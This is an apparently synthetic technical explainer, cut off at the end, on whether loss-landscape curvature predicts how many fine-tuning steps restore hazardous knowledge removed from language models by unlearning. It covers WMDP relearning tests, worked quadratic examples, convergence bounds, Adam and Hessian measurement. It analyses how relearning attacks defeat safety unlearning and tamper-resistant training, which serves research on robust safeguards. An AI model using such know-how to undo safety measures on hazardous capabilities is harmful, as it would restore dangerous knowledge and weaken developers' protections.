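# Loss curvature as a predictor of how hard an unlearned language model is to retrain

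## Unlearning, relearning and the curvature of the loss

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen skill or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Today it is usually applied to large language models, which predict text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers may want such a model to forget personal data, a copyrighted novel, or facts useful to someone building a biological weapon. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would work but is too expensive, so they train the finished model a little further with a different objective. However, a short round of ordinary training on related text, known as relearning, often brings the skill back, sometimes within a few dozen updates of the weights.

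Some unlearned models take more updates to retrain than others. One suggested explanation is the curvature of the loss, the number that training reduces. Curvature here means how sharply the loss bends as the weights move away from those of the unlearned model. Researchers disagree about whether it predicts the number of updates, and about whether higher curvature means more updates or fewer.

### Taking knowledge out, and checking that it is gone

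Unlearning starts from a forget set, text representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, text representing what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon ruins the whole model, which then produces gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats forget-set answers as dispreferred and lowers their probability relative to the probability the original model gave them. The training updates for an answer shrink once its probability has fallen far enough, and an added loss term usually maintains performance on the retain set.

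Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, at one chosen layer. It pushes them towards a large, fixed vector with a random direction when the text is hazardous, and penalizes any change in them when the text is harmless. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and WMDP, the test that most later work uses. WMDP has 3,668 four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, 1,273 of them in biology, and random guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

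A score near chance may mean that the knowledge has left the weights, or that it is still there but the model no longer expresses it. Further training helps to tell these apart, and Li and colleagues already reported that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget corpus restored the lost performance on that part of WMDP. But if the training text contains the answers, the model may have learned them again from the text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled this out by using facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained on four fifths of them and tested on the remaining fifth. For knowledge from the original training run, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, so most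 of the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that retraining on public articles from outside the forget set can reverse unlearning, even when the articles are only loosely related to the forgotten topic.

### One relearning test from start to finish

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a test that counts training steps, the kind of test that matters most for curvature. They took models that other groups had unlearned on hazardous biology and split the WMDP biology questions into 1,020 for training and 255 for testing. The RMU model began at 25.9% accuracy, about chance, while an eight-billion-weight Llama model with no unlearning began at 48.2%.

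Next they fine-tuned all the weights on the training questions in batches of six. Each batch produced one update, or step, so one pass through the questions took 170 steps. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when it reached 510 steps (three passes), or when the model's perplexity on ordinary text had doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a doubling means the training has damaged the model. They repeated each run with three random seeds and at five learning rates (the learning rate scales every update).

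At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the RMU model had not reached the threshold after 510 steps, though it was close at 55.8%. It needed 40 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and an average of 23 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Changing the learning rate alone can therefore change the step count by a factor of more than twenty, so a step count is of very little use without its learning rate.

The 60% threshold is well above the 48.2% that the model without unlearning scored, so even that model had to learn something to reach it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it took 20 steps, while the RMU model took 30. By that comparison, unlearning accounts for about ten of the RMU model's steps, and the other 20 are ordinary learning.

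### Gradient, Hessian, flat and sharp

The usual loss for a language model is the prediction loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, averaged over a body of text. L depends on the model's weights, written as a vector θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and its length, the gradient norm, measures how steep the loss is at θ. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite to the gradient.

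Slopes change from place to place, and the Hessian H records how. It is the square table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for every pair of weights. Together the gradient and the Hessian give the standard approximation for a small move δ of the weights:

$$L(\theta+\delta)\;\approx\;L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

For certain directions v, the Hessian H only stretches or flips v, so that Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature along v. The top eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply, and much of the literature calls it sharpness.

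With two weights, we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, where one weight is the east–west position and the other is the north–south position. Suppose the landscape is a narrow valley running north to south, with height ½(100a² + b²), where a is the distance east of the lowest point and b is the distance north. The Hessian's eigenvalues are then 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 east from the lowest point raises the loss by 0.5, and moving 0.1 north raises it by 0.005. The condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest to its smallest singular value, is 100. A point is in a flat region if small moves in any direction hardly change the height, and it is sharp if some small move changes the height a lot.

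The singular values of a Hessian are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss no eigenvalue is negative, so the two are the same. Elsewhere the loss can curve downwards in some directions, which gives negative eigenvalues, and the largest singular value may come from one of these. Rosati and colleagues state their results in terms of the largest singular value, so their quantity can differ from the top eigenvalue away from a minimum. Curvature also differs from steepness, which the gradient measures. The gradient can be large where the loss has no curvature, as on an even slope, and small where the loss is high, as on a plateau.

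### Three losses on the same weights

Each of these quantities belongs to a particular loss, and in unlearning at least three are in play. The forget loss is the prediction loss on the forget set; unlearning leaves it high, and relearning drives it down. The retain loss is its counterpart on the retain set, and developers want it to stay low. The unlearning objective is what the unlearning method actually minimizes. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write it in the general form

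$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{u}(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_{r}(\theta)$$

where the first term rewards forgetting, the second is the retain loss, and λ sets the balance between them. (Their own name for the first term is "forget loss", which invites confusion with the prediction loss on the same data.)

In gradient ascent, the first term is the negative of the forget loss. Its Hessian is therefore the negative of the forget loss's Hessian, so the unlearning term curves downwards most in the direction where the forget loss curves upwards most.

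NPO separates the two losses further. Write r for the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the original one. The NPO loss averages (2/β) log(1 + r^β) over the forget set, where β is a positive constant. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla \ell_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The gradient of the forget loss contains the same ∇ log π_θ, with the opposite sign and without the fraction in front. That fraction equals 1 before unlearning begins, when r = 1. Once r^β has fallen to 0.01 it is about 0.02, and the NPO gradient for that answer is fifty times shorter than the gradient of the forget loss. Zhang and colleagues worked through a small linear classifier in which the prediction-loss gradient on an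 already forgotten example does not shrink at all as unlearning proceeds.

An unlearned model can therefore be at or near a minimum of the unlearning objective while the forget loss is high and its gradient is far from zero. The retain term is a further reason to expect this, because at a minimum of the sum the gradients of the two terms cancel, and neither has to be zero. Retraining on the forget set then starts from a point where the forget loss can still have a nonzero gradient, and the unlearning objective does not guarantee that this gradient is small.

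The claim that an unlearned model lies in a flat region is incomplete unless it names the loss. Fan and colleagues derive their argument for the curvature of the unlearning term, but they plot the prediction loss on the forget set. Rosati and colleagues refer to the Hessian of whatever loss the person doing the fine-tuning minimizes. In a relearning test, that is the forget loss or something close to it.

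### What can count as difficulty

Researchers measure how hard relearning is in three main ways. The number of steps needed to reach a set score, as in the WMDP test above, bears most directly on curvature, because curvature is meant to predict how fast a model relearns. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, so "forty steps" alone cannot show whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. They add that some methods specifically slow fine-tuning, which raises the count without removing any knowledge. The ideal baseline would be a model that never saw the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses that comparison to define success. A model retrained without the forget set should not recover the forgotten content after the same harmless fine-tuning.

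Another measure is accuracy after a fixed amount of retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses it with the four-fifths design of Deeb and Roger. One variant of RMU rises from 28.0% to 50.5% on held-out cybersecurity questions, while a different method rises only from 22.8% to 26.4% on biology. Such results depend on both how fast the model relearns and how much knowledge it kept. If the knowledge is gone, accuracy on held-out facts stays low however fast the loss on the training facts falls.

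The third option is the number of examples needed. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models trained for 1,000 steps on 2, 5 or 10 forget questions correctly answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 held-out questions, respectively, though these samples are very small. In the same paper, a model trained on two of five forgotten topics correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Accuracy was levelling off at 15%, so there might be no number of steps after which the model would answer, say, half the questions correctly.

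So the measures can disagree, and longer training does not always recover more. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues on invented author biographies, relearning success dropped again after 40 steps. Recovery may also have little to do with the forgotten knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had broadly damaged. Relearning raised its accuracy on the forget questions by 17 percentage points, but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so the training had partly repaired a broken model.

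### Two opposite predictions

Fan and colleagues treat relearning as a small displacement of the weights. In their account, low curvature protects the unlearned model because a small displacement changes little where the loss is flat, so relearning should take longer. Rosati and colleagues treat relearning as a descent that needs a workable step size. In their account, high curvature protects the model because large steps overshoot where the loss bends sharply, so training must take smaller steps and more of them. They say that simply flattening the landscape is unlikely to help, because it would allow larger stable learning rates. Taken at face value, the first argument implies that relearning takes fewer steps as the top eigenvalue rises, and the second implies that it takes more.

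## How curvature enters the number of training steps

Both predictions can hold for the same loss. A quadratic loss with two weights is enough to show this, because the number of steps on a quadratic can be calculated exactly from the curvatures and the learning rate.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic

Take a single weight x and the loss f(x) = ½ax², which has curvature a everywhere and its lowest point at x = 0. The slope at x is ax. Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the slope, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, and after t steps

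$$x_t=(1-\eta a)^t\,x_0$$

If ηa is between 0 and 1, x shrinks towards zero without changing sign, and if ηa = 1, a single step reaches the minimum. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If ηa is above 2, each step ends further away and training diverges, so the learning rate has to stay below 2/a.

With many weights, the eigenvectors of the Hessian give perpendicular directions. The error along each direction changes independently, by a factor of |1 − ηλ| per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. Because all directions share one learning rate, training diverges once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, however gently the loss curves elsewhere. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows this with curvatures of 20 and 1,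 for which the limit is 0.1. Gradient descent converges in both directions at a learning rate of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges in the steep direction while still converging in the gentle one.

### Two curvatures and one lost skill

Now give the two directions curvatures a and b = 1, where a is the larger, and let the lost skill lie along b. In other words, unlearning has pushed the weights some distance along the gentle direction, and relearning has to bring them back. Count the steps until the remaining error is a tenth of the original. (The loss grows with the square of the distance, so this is a hundredfold cut in the loss above its minimum.)

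Suppose the person retraining the model adjusts the learning rate to the curvature by setting it to 1/a, half the limit. Each step leaves a fraction 1 − 1/a of the error along the gentle direction. For a = 10 that fraction is 0.9, and relearning takes 22 steps. For a = 100 it takes 230 steps, and for a = 1,000 it takes 2,302. The loss along the skill's own direction is identical in all three cases, and relearning slows only because the steep direction forces a lower learning rate. The best single rate, 2/(a + b), roughly halves these counts but does not change how they grow. Rosati and colleagues plot a similar case to illustrate the link between curvature and speed, with one curvature fixed at 1 and the largest learning rate that converges.

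Suppose instead that the learning rate is fixed at 0.001, perhaps copied from an earlier project. Each step leaves 0.999 of the error along b, whatever a is, so relearning takes 2,302 steps in all three cases. Training stays stable even at a = 1,000, since the limit on curvature is 2/0.001 = 2,000. Raising b from 1 to 10 cuts the number of steps to 230. If the lost skill lies along a instead, a larger a speeds up relearning.

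| Curvature a | Rate 1/a, skill along b = 1 | Rate 0.001, skill along b = 1 | Rate 0.001, skill along a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 steps | 2,302 steps | 230 steps |
| 100 | 230 steps | 2,302 steps | 22 steps |
| 1,000 | 2,302 steps | 2,302 steps | 1 step |

The step counts for the adjusted rate match the prediction of Rosati and colleagues, while those on the far right match that of Fan and colleagues, who expect flatter losses to slow relearning. The top eigenvalue takes the same three values in both sets. Whether higher curvature means more or fewer training steps depends on whether the lost skill lies in the steep direction or a gentle one, and on whether the person retraining the model lowers the learning rate as curvature rises.

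### Learning rates and directions in real models

The WMDP relearning test at five learning rates gives a hint about how often curvature limits the rate in practice. On a quadratic, when the learning rate is far below the limit, doubling it halves the number of steps, so the product of the two stays constant. TAR, one of the models that Rosati and colleagues tested, had been trained to resist tampering. It took 126 steps to recover at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 76 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 66 at 10⁻⁵. The products are nearly constant, at 6.3, 6.1 and 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁶ the run ended after 510 steps, a product of only 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the model had not recovered. Over this range the learning rate was small, and there is no sign that curvature slowed retraining. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ the number of steps stopped falling and again averaged 66, though with wide variation between seeds. Curvature could be the reason, but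 so could other things.

It is harder to say which direction the lost skill lies along. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that, early in training, a classifier's gradient comes to lie almost entirely in the span of a few top eigenvectors of the Hessian, as many as there are classes. If that were true of an unlearned model's forget loss, relearning would mostly move along directions of high curvature, and more curvature would speed it up at a fixed learning rate. But a language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next word, so the result does not carry over directly.

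Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, work with a quantity that settles the matter for any given model. They call it directional sharpness. For gradient descent it is an average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues,

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{dir}}=\frac{\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}$$

where c_i is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. A single step lowers the loss, in the quadratic approximation, as long as η is below 2/λ_dir. When the gradient points along the top eigenvector, λ_dir equals the top eigenvalue, and otherwise it is smaller. In small image classifiers trained on the whole dataset at once, λ_dir stayed nearly constant early in training while the top eigenvalue rose, and then jumped up to the same level. So the gradient does not always follow the steepest curvature, and the gap between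 the two numbers measures how far it departs.

Over more than a few steps, however, the top eigenvalue still limits the learning rate, even if the gradient has almost no component in that direction. In the example with a = 1,000 and the skill along b, the first step at a learning rate of 0.1 makes good progress. But if the weights are also off by a millionth in the steep direction, each step multiplies that error by −99. After three steps it is almost as large as the original error along b, and the curvature in its direction is a thousand times higher. The loss diverges, and the person retraining the model has to start again with a lower rate.

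The loss on ordinary text can also limit the learning rate, because someone who relearns a skill usually wants the rest of the model to keep working. This limit depends on how sharply that loss curves along the relearning update. Kalra and colleagues measured this cross-curvature while preparing to fine-tune OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, on mathematics. When the training mix was mostly mathematics, the curvature of the pre-training loss along the update was about ten times that of the other losses they checked. The pre-training loss was therefore the first to rise as the learning rate grew. If relearning resembles this case, the usable learning rate could be small even when the forget loss is quite flat.

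### What the general bounds guarantee

Results that extend beyond quadratic losses use a smoothness constant L, defined so that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L times d. L is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value at every point, so a single sharply curved spot makes L large.

Rosati and colleagues rely on two such results. For gradient descent with learning rate 1/L, the gradient norm is sure to have fallen to ε at some point within k steps if

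$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\left(L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the point that training approaches. The proof is short. Each step lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient norm divided by 2L. The total drop cannot exceed f(θ₀) − f(θ*), so the gradient cannot stay large for long, and the smallest squared gradient norm in k steps is at most 2L(f(θ₀) − f(θ*))/k. The loss gap, in turn, is at most ½L times the squared distance, and putting this in gives the square of L.

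The other result concerns Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, and holds for convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere. It guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum once

$$k\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

A tenfold increase in L thus multiplies the first count by 100 and the second by about 3.2. The first figure is higher than necessary for an unlearned model, because the initial forget loss is easy to measure and stopping the proof one line earlier gives a count of 2L(f(θ₀) − f(θ*))/ε², which grows only in proportion to L for a given loss gap.

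Both results give a number of steps that is enough for any loss with that L, including the least favourable one, so a particular loss may need far fewer. In the earlier example, suppose a = 1,000, the weights start one unit away along b, and the target is a tenth of the starting gradient. The first bound is 100 million steps and the tighter version is 100,000, while gradient descent needs 2,302. If the skill lies along a instead, the bound is 100 steps and gradient descent needs one. A higher L therefore weakens the guarantee but does not prove that training will be slow.

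Rosati and colleagues add that no method using only gradients can beat Nesterov's rate. This limit holds for the hardest convex loss with a given L. The forget loss of an unlearned model need not be that hardest case, and it is generally not convex.

Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2020), in *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models*, calculated how far typical behavior departs from the worst case in large least-squares problems with random data, where the loss is exactly quadratic. In the noiseless case with many eigenvalues near zero, the squared gradient norm after k steps of gradient descent falls as 1/(k+1)² in the worst case and as 0.15/k^2.5 in the typical case, both on the same scale and with the same top eigenvalue. To reach one millionth on that scale, the worst case takes 999 steps and the typical case about 118. They differ because the typical speed depends on many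 eigenvalues, and the top one is only the upper end of their range.

A third kind of bound uses the condition number. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, start from the standard result for losses whose curvature is everywhere above some positive minimum:

$$\lVert w_t-w_*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^t\lVert w_0-w_*\rVert^2$$

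This bound is much closer in the worked example. For a = 1,000, it guarantees the tenfold cut after 4,603 steps, twice the true number. It includes the gentle direction, which the bounds based on L leave out. But Paquette and colleagues point out that the smallest curvature tends to vanish as a problem grows, and then the bound gives no guarantee. It also doesn't show whether the lost skill lies along the flattest direction.

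### Starting far from a minimum

An unlearned model begins relearning at a high forget loss, and the quadratic approximation is only guaranteed to hold near the point where it is made. There is some evidence that it holds over the length of a training step. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion weights, as it unlearned part of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. At step 10, they moved the weights along the gradient of the forget loss by various amounts, measured the loss at each, and did the same for the retain loss. Quadratic curves fitted both sets of points well, and they report good fits in most iterations.

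They then used the fit to set the learning rate. Every ten steps, their method evaluates the retain loss a little way forwards and backwards along the update, fits a quadratic through the three values and chooses the rate at its lowest point. With fixed rates, the same method was sensitive to the choice: at 10⁻⁵ the model failed to unlearn, while at 10⁻⁴ its score on the retain set fell from 100% to around 50%. Curvature along the update is therefore a usable guide to step size in a language model. However, these fits were made during unlearning, while the forget loss was rising, and each covers only one line through weight space and about one step. They provide little evidence about the several dozen steps of retraining that bring the loss back down, and none about the top eigenvalue.

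Low curvature is also harder to interpret when the loss is high, because it can occur on a steep slope as well as on a plateau. For a model choosing between two possible next words, with probability p on the right one, the loss is −log p. As a function of the model's score for the right word, the loss has a slope of size 1 − p and a curvature of p(1 − p). As p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the size of the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.999 and the curvature falls from 0.25 to about 0.001. A model that confidently gives the wrong word is therefore on a steep, almost straight slope, where large steps are safe and each one reduces the loss. The layers between the weights and the score add more curvature, so the effect on the full Hessian is less clear. Still, an unlearned model could have a low top eigenvalue and relearn quickly. Distinguishing this case from a plateau also requires the gradient norm,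 which the bounds in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) include.

In some directions the loss curves downwards, so λ is negative. Then 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 for every learning rate, and gradient descent always diverges along that eigenvector, as Cohen and colleagues note. On a real loss, the weights move away from the ridge at growing speed and the loss falls. With a learning rate of 0.001, their distance from the ridge grows tenfold in 25 steps if λ = −100, and in four if λ = −1,000. Strong negative curvature therefore speeds up relearning. But L bounds the largest singular value, so a large negative eigenvalue raises the number of steps that the guarantee allows for, as a large positive one does.

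### Curvature that changes during training

The Hessian at the unlearned model describes the loss near the starting weights, and relearning moves away from them. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, the top eigenvalue nearly always rose during training, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic predicts. But training did not diverge. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the top eigenvalue stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches.

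One of their image classifiers shows how far off this can make a prediction based on curvature. When it was trained with extremely small steps, its top eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. But at a rate of 0.16 the network trained in 329 steps, fifty times faster, because the large steps kept it out of the sharply curved regions. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current top eigenvalue, much as the bounds assume, but a rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial value did far better.

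A model that starts out too sharp for its learning rate may also recover. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a "catapult phase", in which large learning rates drive the top eigenvalue down before it climbs back to 2/η. The loss typically rises sharply before the model settles in a flatter region. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a step did not raise the loss until the learning rate reached 40 divided by the top eigenvalue, twenty times the quadratic limit. Someone retraining an unlearned model may therefore be able to use a learning rate above the apparent limit set by its initial curvature, although a catapult could also damage the model's other capabilities.

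It is unclear how much sharpening happens in a relearning run. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), progressive sharpening is stronger with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. The WMDP relearning test used a small dataset and small batches, which should weaken sharpening, although its deep network should strengthen it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the top eigenvalue rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle, so a model that unlearning has already made sharp might not sharpen further. Kalra and colleagues found that curvature along the update fell early in the training of OLMo-2 7B, then rose through the rest of its four trillion tokens of pre-training and 50 billion tokens of later training. A relearning run of a few dozen steps is far shorter, which is a reason to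 think that the initial Hessian stays roughly valid, but these experiments do not test this.

### Small batches and Adam

Relearning uses small batches, each with its own gradient and Hessian. A step can overshoot on the batch that produced it even when the loss over the whole dataset is gently curved. For this reason, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that the top eigenvalue of the full loss can mislead, and instead measures curvature along the random update direction. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that with small batches the top eigenvalue does not settle at a value predictable from the learning rate, though large steps and small batches both steer training towards lower curvature.

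The choice of optimizer matters more. Few people fine-tune language models with plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for their relearning runs. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient, so weights with large gradients get smaller learning rates. Adam also averages recent gradients, and the parameter β₁ sets how far back this average reaches.

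Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, worked out what this does to the stability limit. If P is the diagonal matrix of the divisors, the limit applies to the preconditioned Hessian:

$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}\right)\;<\;\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}$$

At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 38/η, nineteen times the limit for plain gradient descent. The formula is exact for fixed divisors on a quadratic, but Adam's divisors keep changing. Still, in experiments that trained image classifiers with full-batch Adam, the preconditioned eigenvalue rose to about 38/η and stayed there over a range of learning rates, though at extremely small rates it sometimes settled lower. The top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian usually kept rising because the divisors grew to compensate. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam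 at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that combining momentum and rescaling in this way may explain why Adam is so forgiving.

In the worked example, Adam's rescaling can remove curvature from the number of steps entirely. If each of the two directions is a single weight, the first weight's gradient and its divisor are both proportional to a, so a cancels, and b cancels in the same way for the second weight. At a given learning rate, Adam then takes the same number of steps in every row of the table. In a real Hessian, each eigenvector mixes many weights, so dividing weight by weight can undo only part of the curvature, and how much depends on the model.

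Under Adam, the TAR results have another possible reading, in which curvature plays little part. While a weight's gradient stays steady, Adam moves that weight by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. The number of steps times the learning rate is then roughly the distance the weights have to move, and a near-constant product of 6 × 10⁻⁴ would measure that distance.

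Rosati and colleagues leave adaptive methods out of their theory because these methods have worse guarantees than Nesterov's, and the guarantees still depend on L. This again compares guarantees, not observed training speed. In some of their experiments, rescaling the weights to raise the curvature moderately made adaptive optimizers faster, which they attribute to larger gradients. At much higher curvature, training diverged.

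## Measuring the top Hessian eigenvalue of a language model

Testing either prediction on a real model requires measuring the curvature of its loss. The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore compute the Hessian's product Hv with chosen vectors v, without ever storing the Hessian itself. Each product has only one entry per weight.

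### Eigenvalues from gradients

Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. It can be approximated by computing the gradient a small distance ε ahead and the same distance behind:

$$Hv\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Granziol and Juarev (2026) use this formula in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. Each product requires two gradient computations, each with one forward and one backward pass through the model. On eight GPUs, one product for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights took about nine seconds on a batch of 64 texts.

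An exact method computes the Hessian-vector product by differentiating the single number ∇L·v, which requires a second backward pass through the first. This removes the error from ε but needs more memory. Granziol (2025) reports in *HessFormer* that one Hessian-vector product for a model with 10 to 100 billion weights needs more memory than one GPU has. Kalra and colleagues report that the fast attention routines in modern training software typically don't support second derivatives.

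The simplest way to find the top eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication scales the component of v along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so v turns towards the direction of largest curvature, and vᵀHv gives the eigenvalue. A few products are enough if the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 1, but if they are 100 and 95, it takes 45 products to increase the ratio between their components tenfold. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so it returns the most negative eigenvalue if that is larger in absolute value than the top one. Using H + cI instead, which adds c to every eigenvalue, corrects this if c is large enough.

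The Lanczos method extracts more information from the same Hessian-vector products. After each multiplication it removes the components along the earlier vectors, so m products give m perpendicular vectors. Restricted to these vectors, H becomes a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H, with the largest and smallest converging first. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular and produce "ghost" copies of eigenvalues. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell after about 100 products unless they stored every vector and kept correcting them to stay perpendicular. For a model with 168 million weights, storing 1,200 vectors took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs.

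Random vectors can also be used to estimate the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the entries of v are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average of vᵀHv is the trace, because the cross terms average to zero. Each vector requires one Hessian-vector product. The trace is a poor substitute for the top eigenvalue, because many small eigenvalues can add up to more than the top one, and negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones. For example, one eigenvalue of 100 and a million of 0.001 give a trace of 1,100.

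The compute needed to measure curvature matters if curvature is used to predict relearning. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Lanczos steps on each of ten batches of eight examples. That is 1,000 Hessian-vector products, which take roughly as much compute as 2,000 gradients. In the WMDP test, the RMU model relearned in 30 updates with batches of six. Retraining the model therefore takes less compute than measuring its spectrum this way, though estimating only the top eigenvalue, with 20 products, would take about as much as a short relearning run. Measuring curvature is worth the compute if it explains why a model resists relearning, or predicts its resistance to training set-ups that nobody has tried.

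### Errors from data, rounding and approximation

Every measurement uses a sample of text. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Granziol and Juarev found that 30 times more data hardly changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Much smaller samples are common. *WinQ* (2026), for example, uses 200,000 tokens. Small batches bias the estimate upward, because the top eigenvalue of an averaged Hessian is never larger than the average of the batches' top eigenvalues. Averaging the top eigenvalues of more batches of the same size does not remove this bias. A relearning set can be small enough to use in full, but each Hessian-vector product then takes as much compute as two passes of training.

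A step ε that is too large mixes in curvature from further away, and one that is too small magnifies rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev estimate errors of about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. In their tests on Pythia-160M, isolated large eigenvalues appeared when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a poor choice of ε can hide the top eigenvalue.

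Many researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Write z for the model's scores for the possible next words, J for their derivatives with respect to the weights, and S for the curvature of the loss as a function of the scores. Then

$$H\;=\;J^{\top}SJ\;+\;\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla^2 z_k$$

for one prediction, averaged over the data. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the first term, which never curves downwards. For the usual prediction loss it equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small moves of the weights change the model's predictions. The approximation drops the second term, the curvature of the network itself weighted by its prediction errors. In image classifiers, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) traced most of the mass of eigenvalues near zero to this term.

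Using the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian is riskier for an unlearned model. As in the earlier example with two possible next words, a confidently wrong model has a large prediction error but almost no curvature in S. The Gauss-Newton matrix can then be close to zero while the Hessian is not. Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices agreed in models trained to predict their text well, but this may not hold for the forget loss after unlearning.

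Treating each layer separately also fails as a shortcut. Granziol and Juarev compared layer-by-layer Hessian-vector products with full ones and found an average relative error of 94% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 121% for a coding model with 1.3 billion. The top eigenvalue of a single layer's block is still useful as a lower bound on the full Hessian's top eigenvalue.

### A few steep directions and many flat ones

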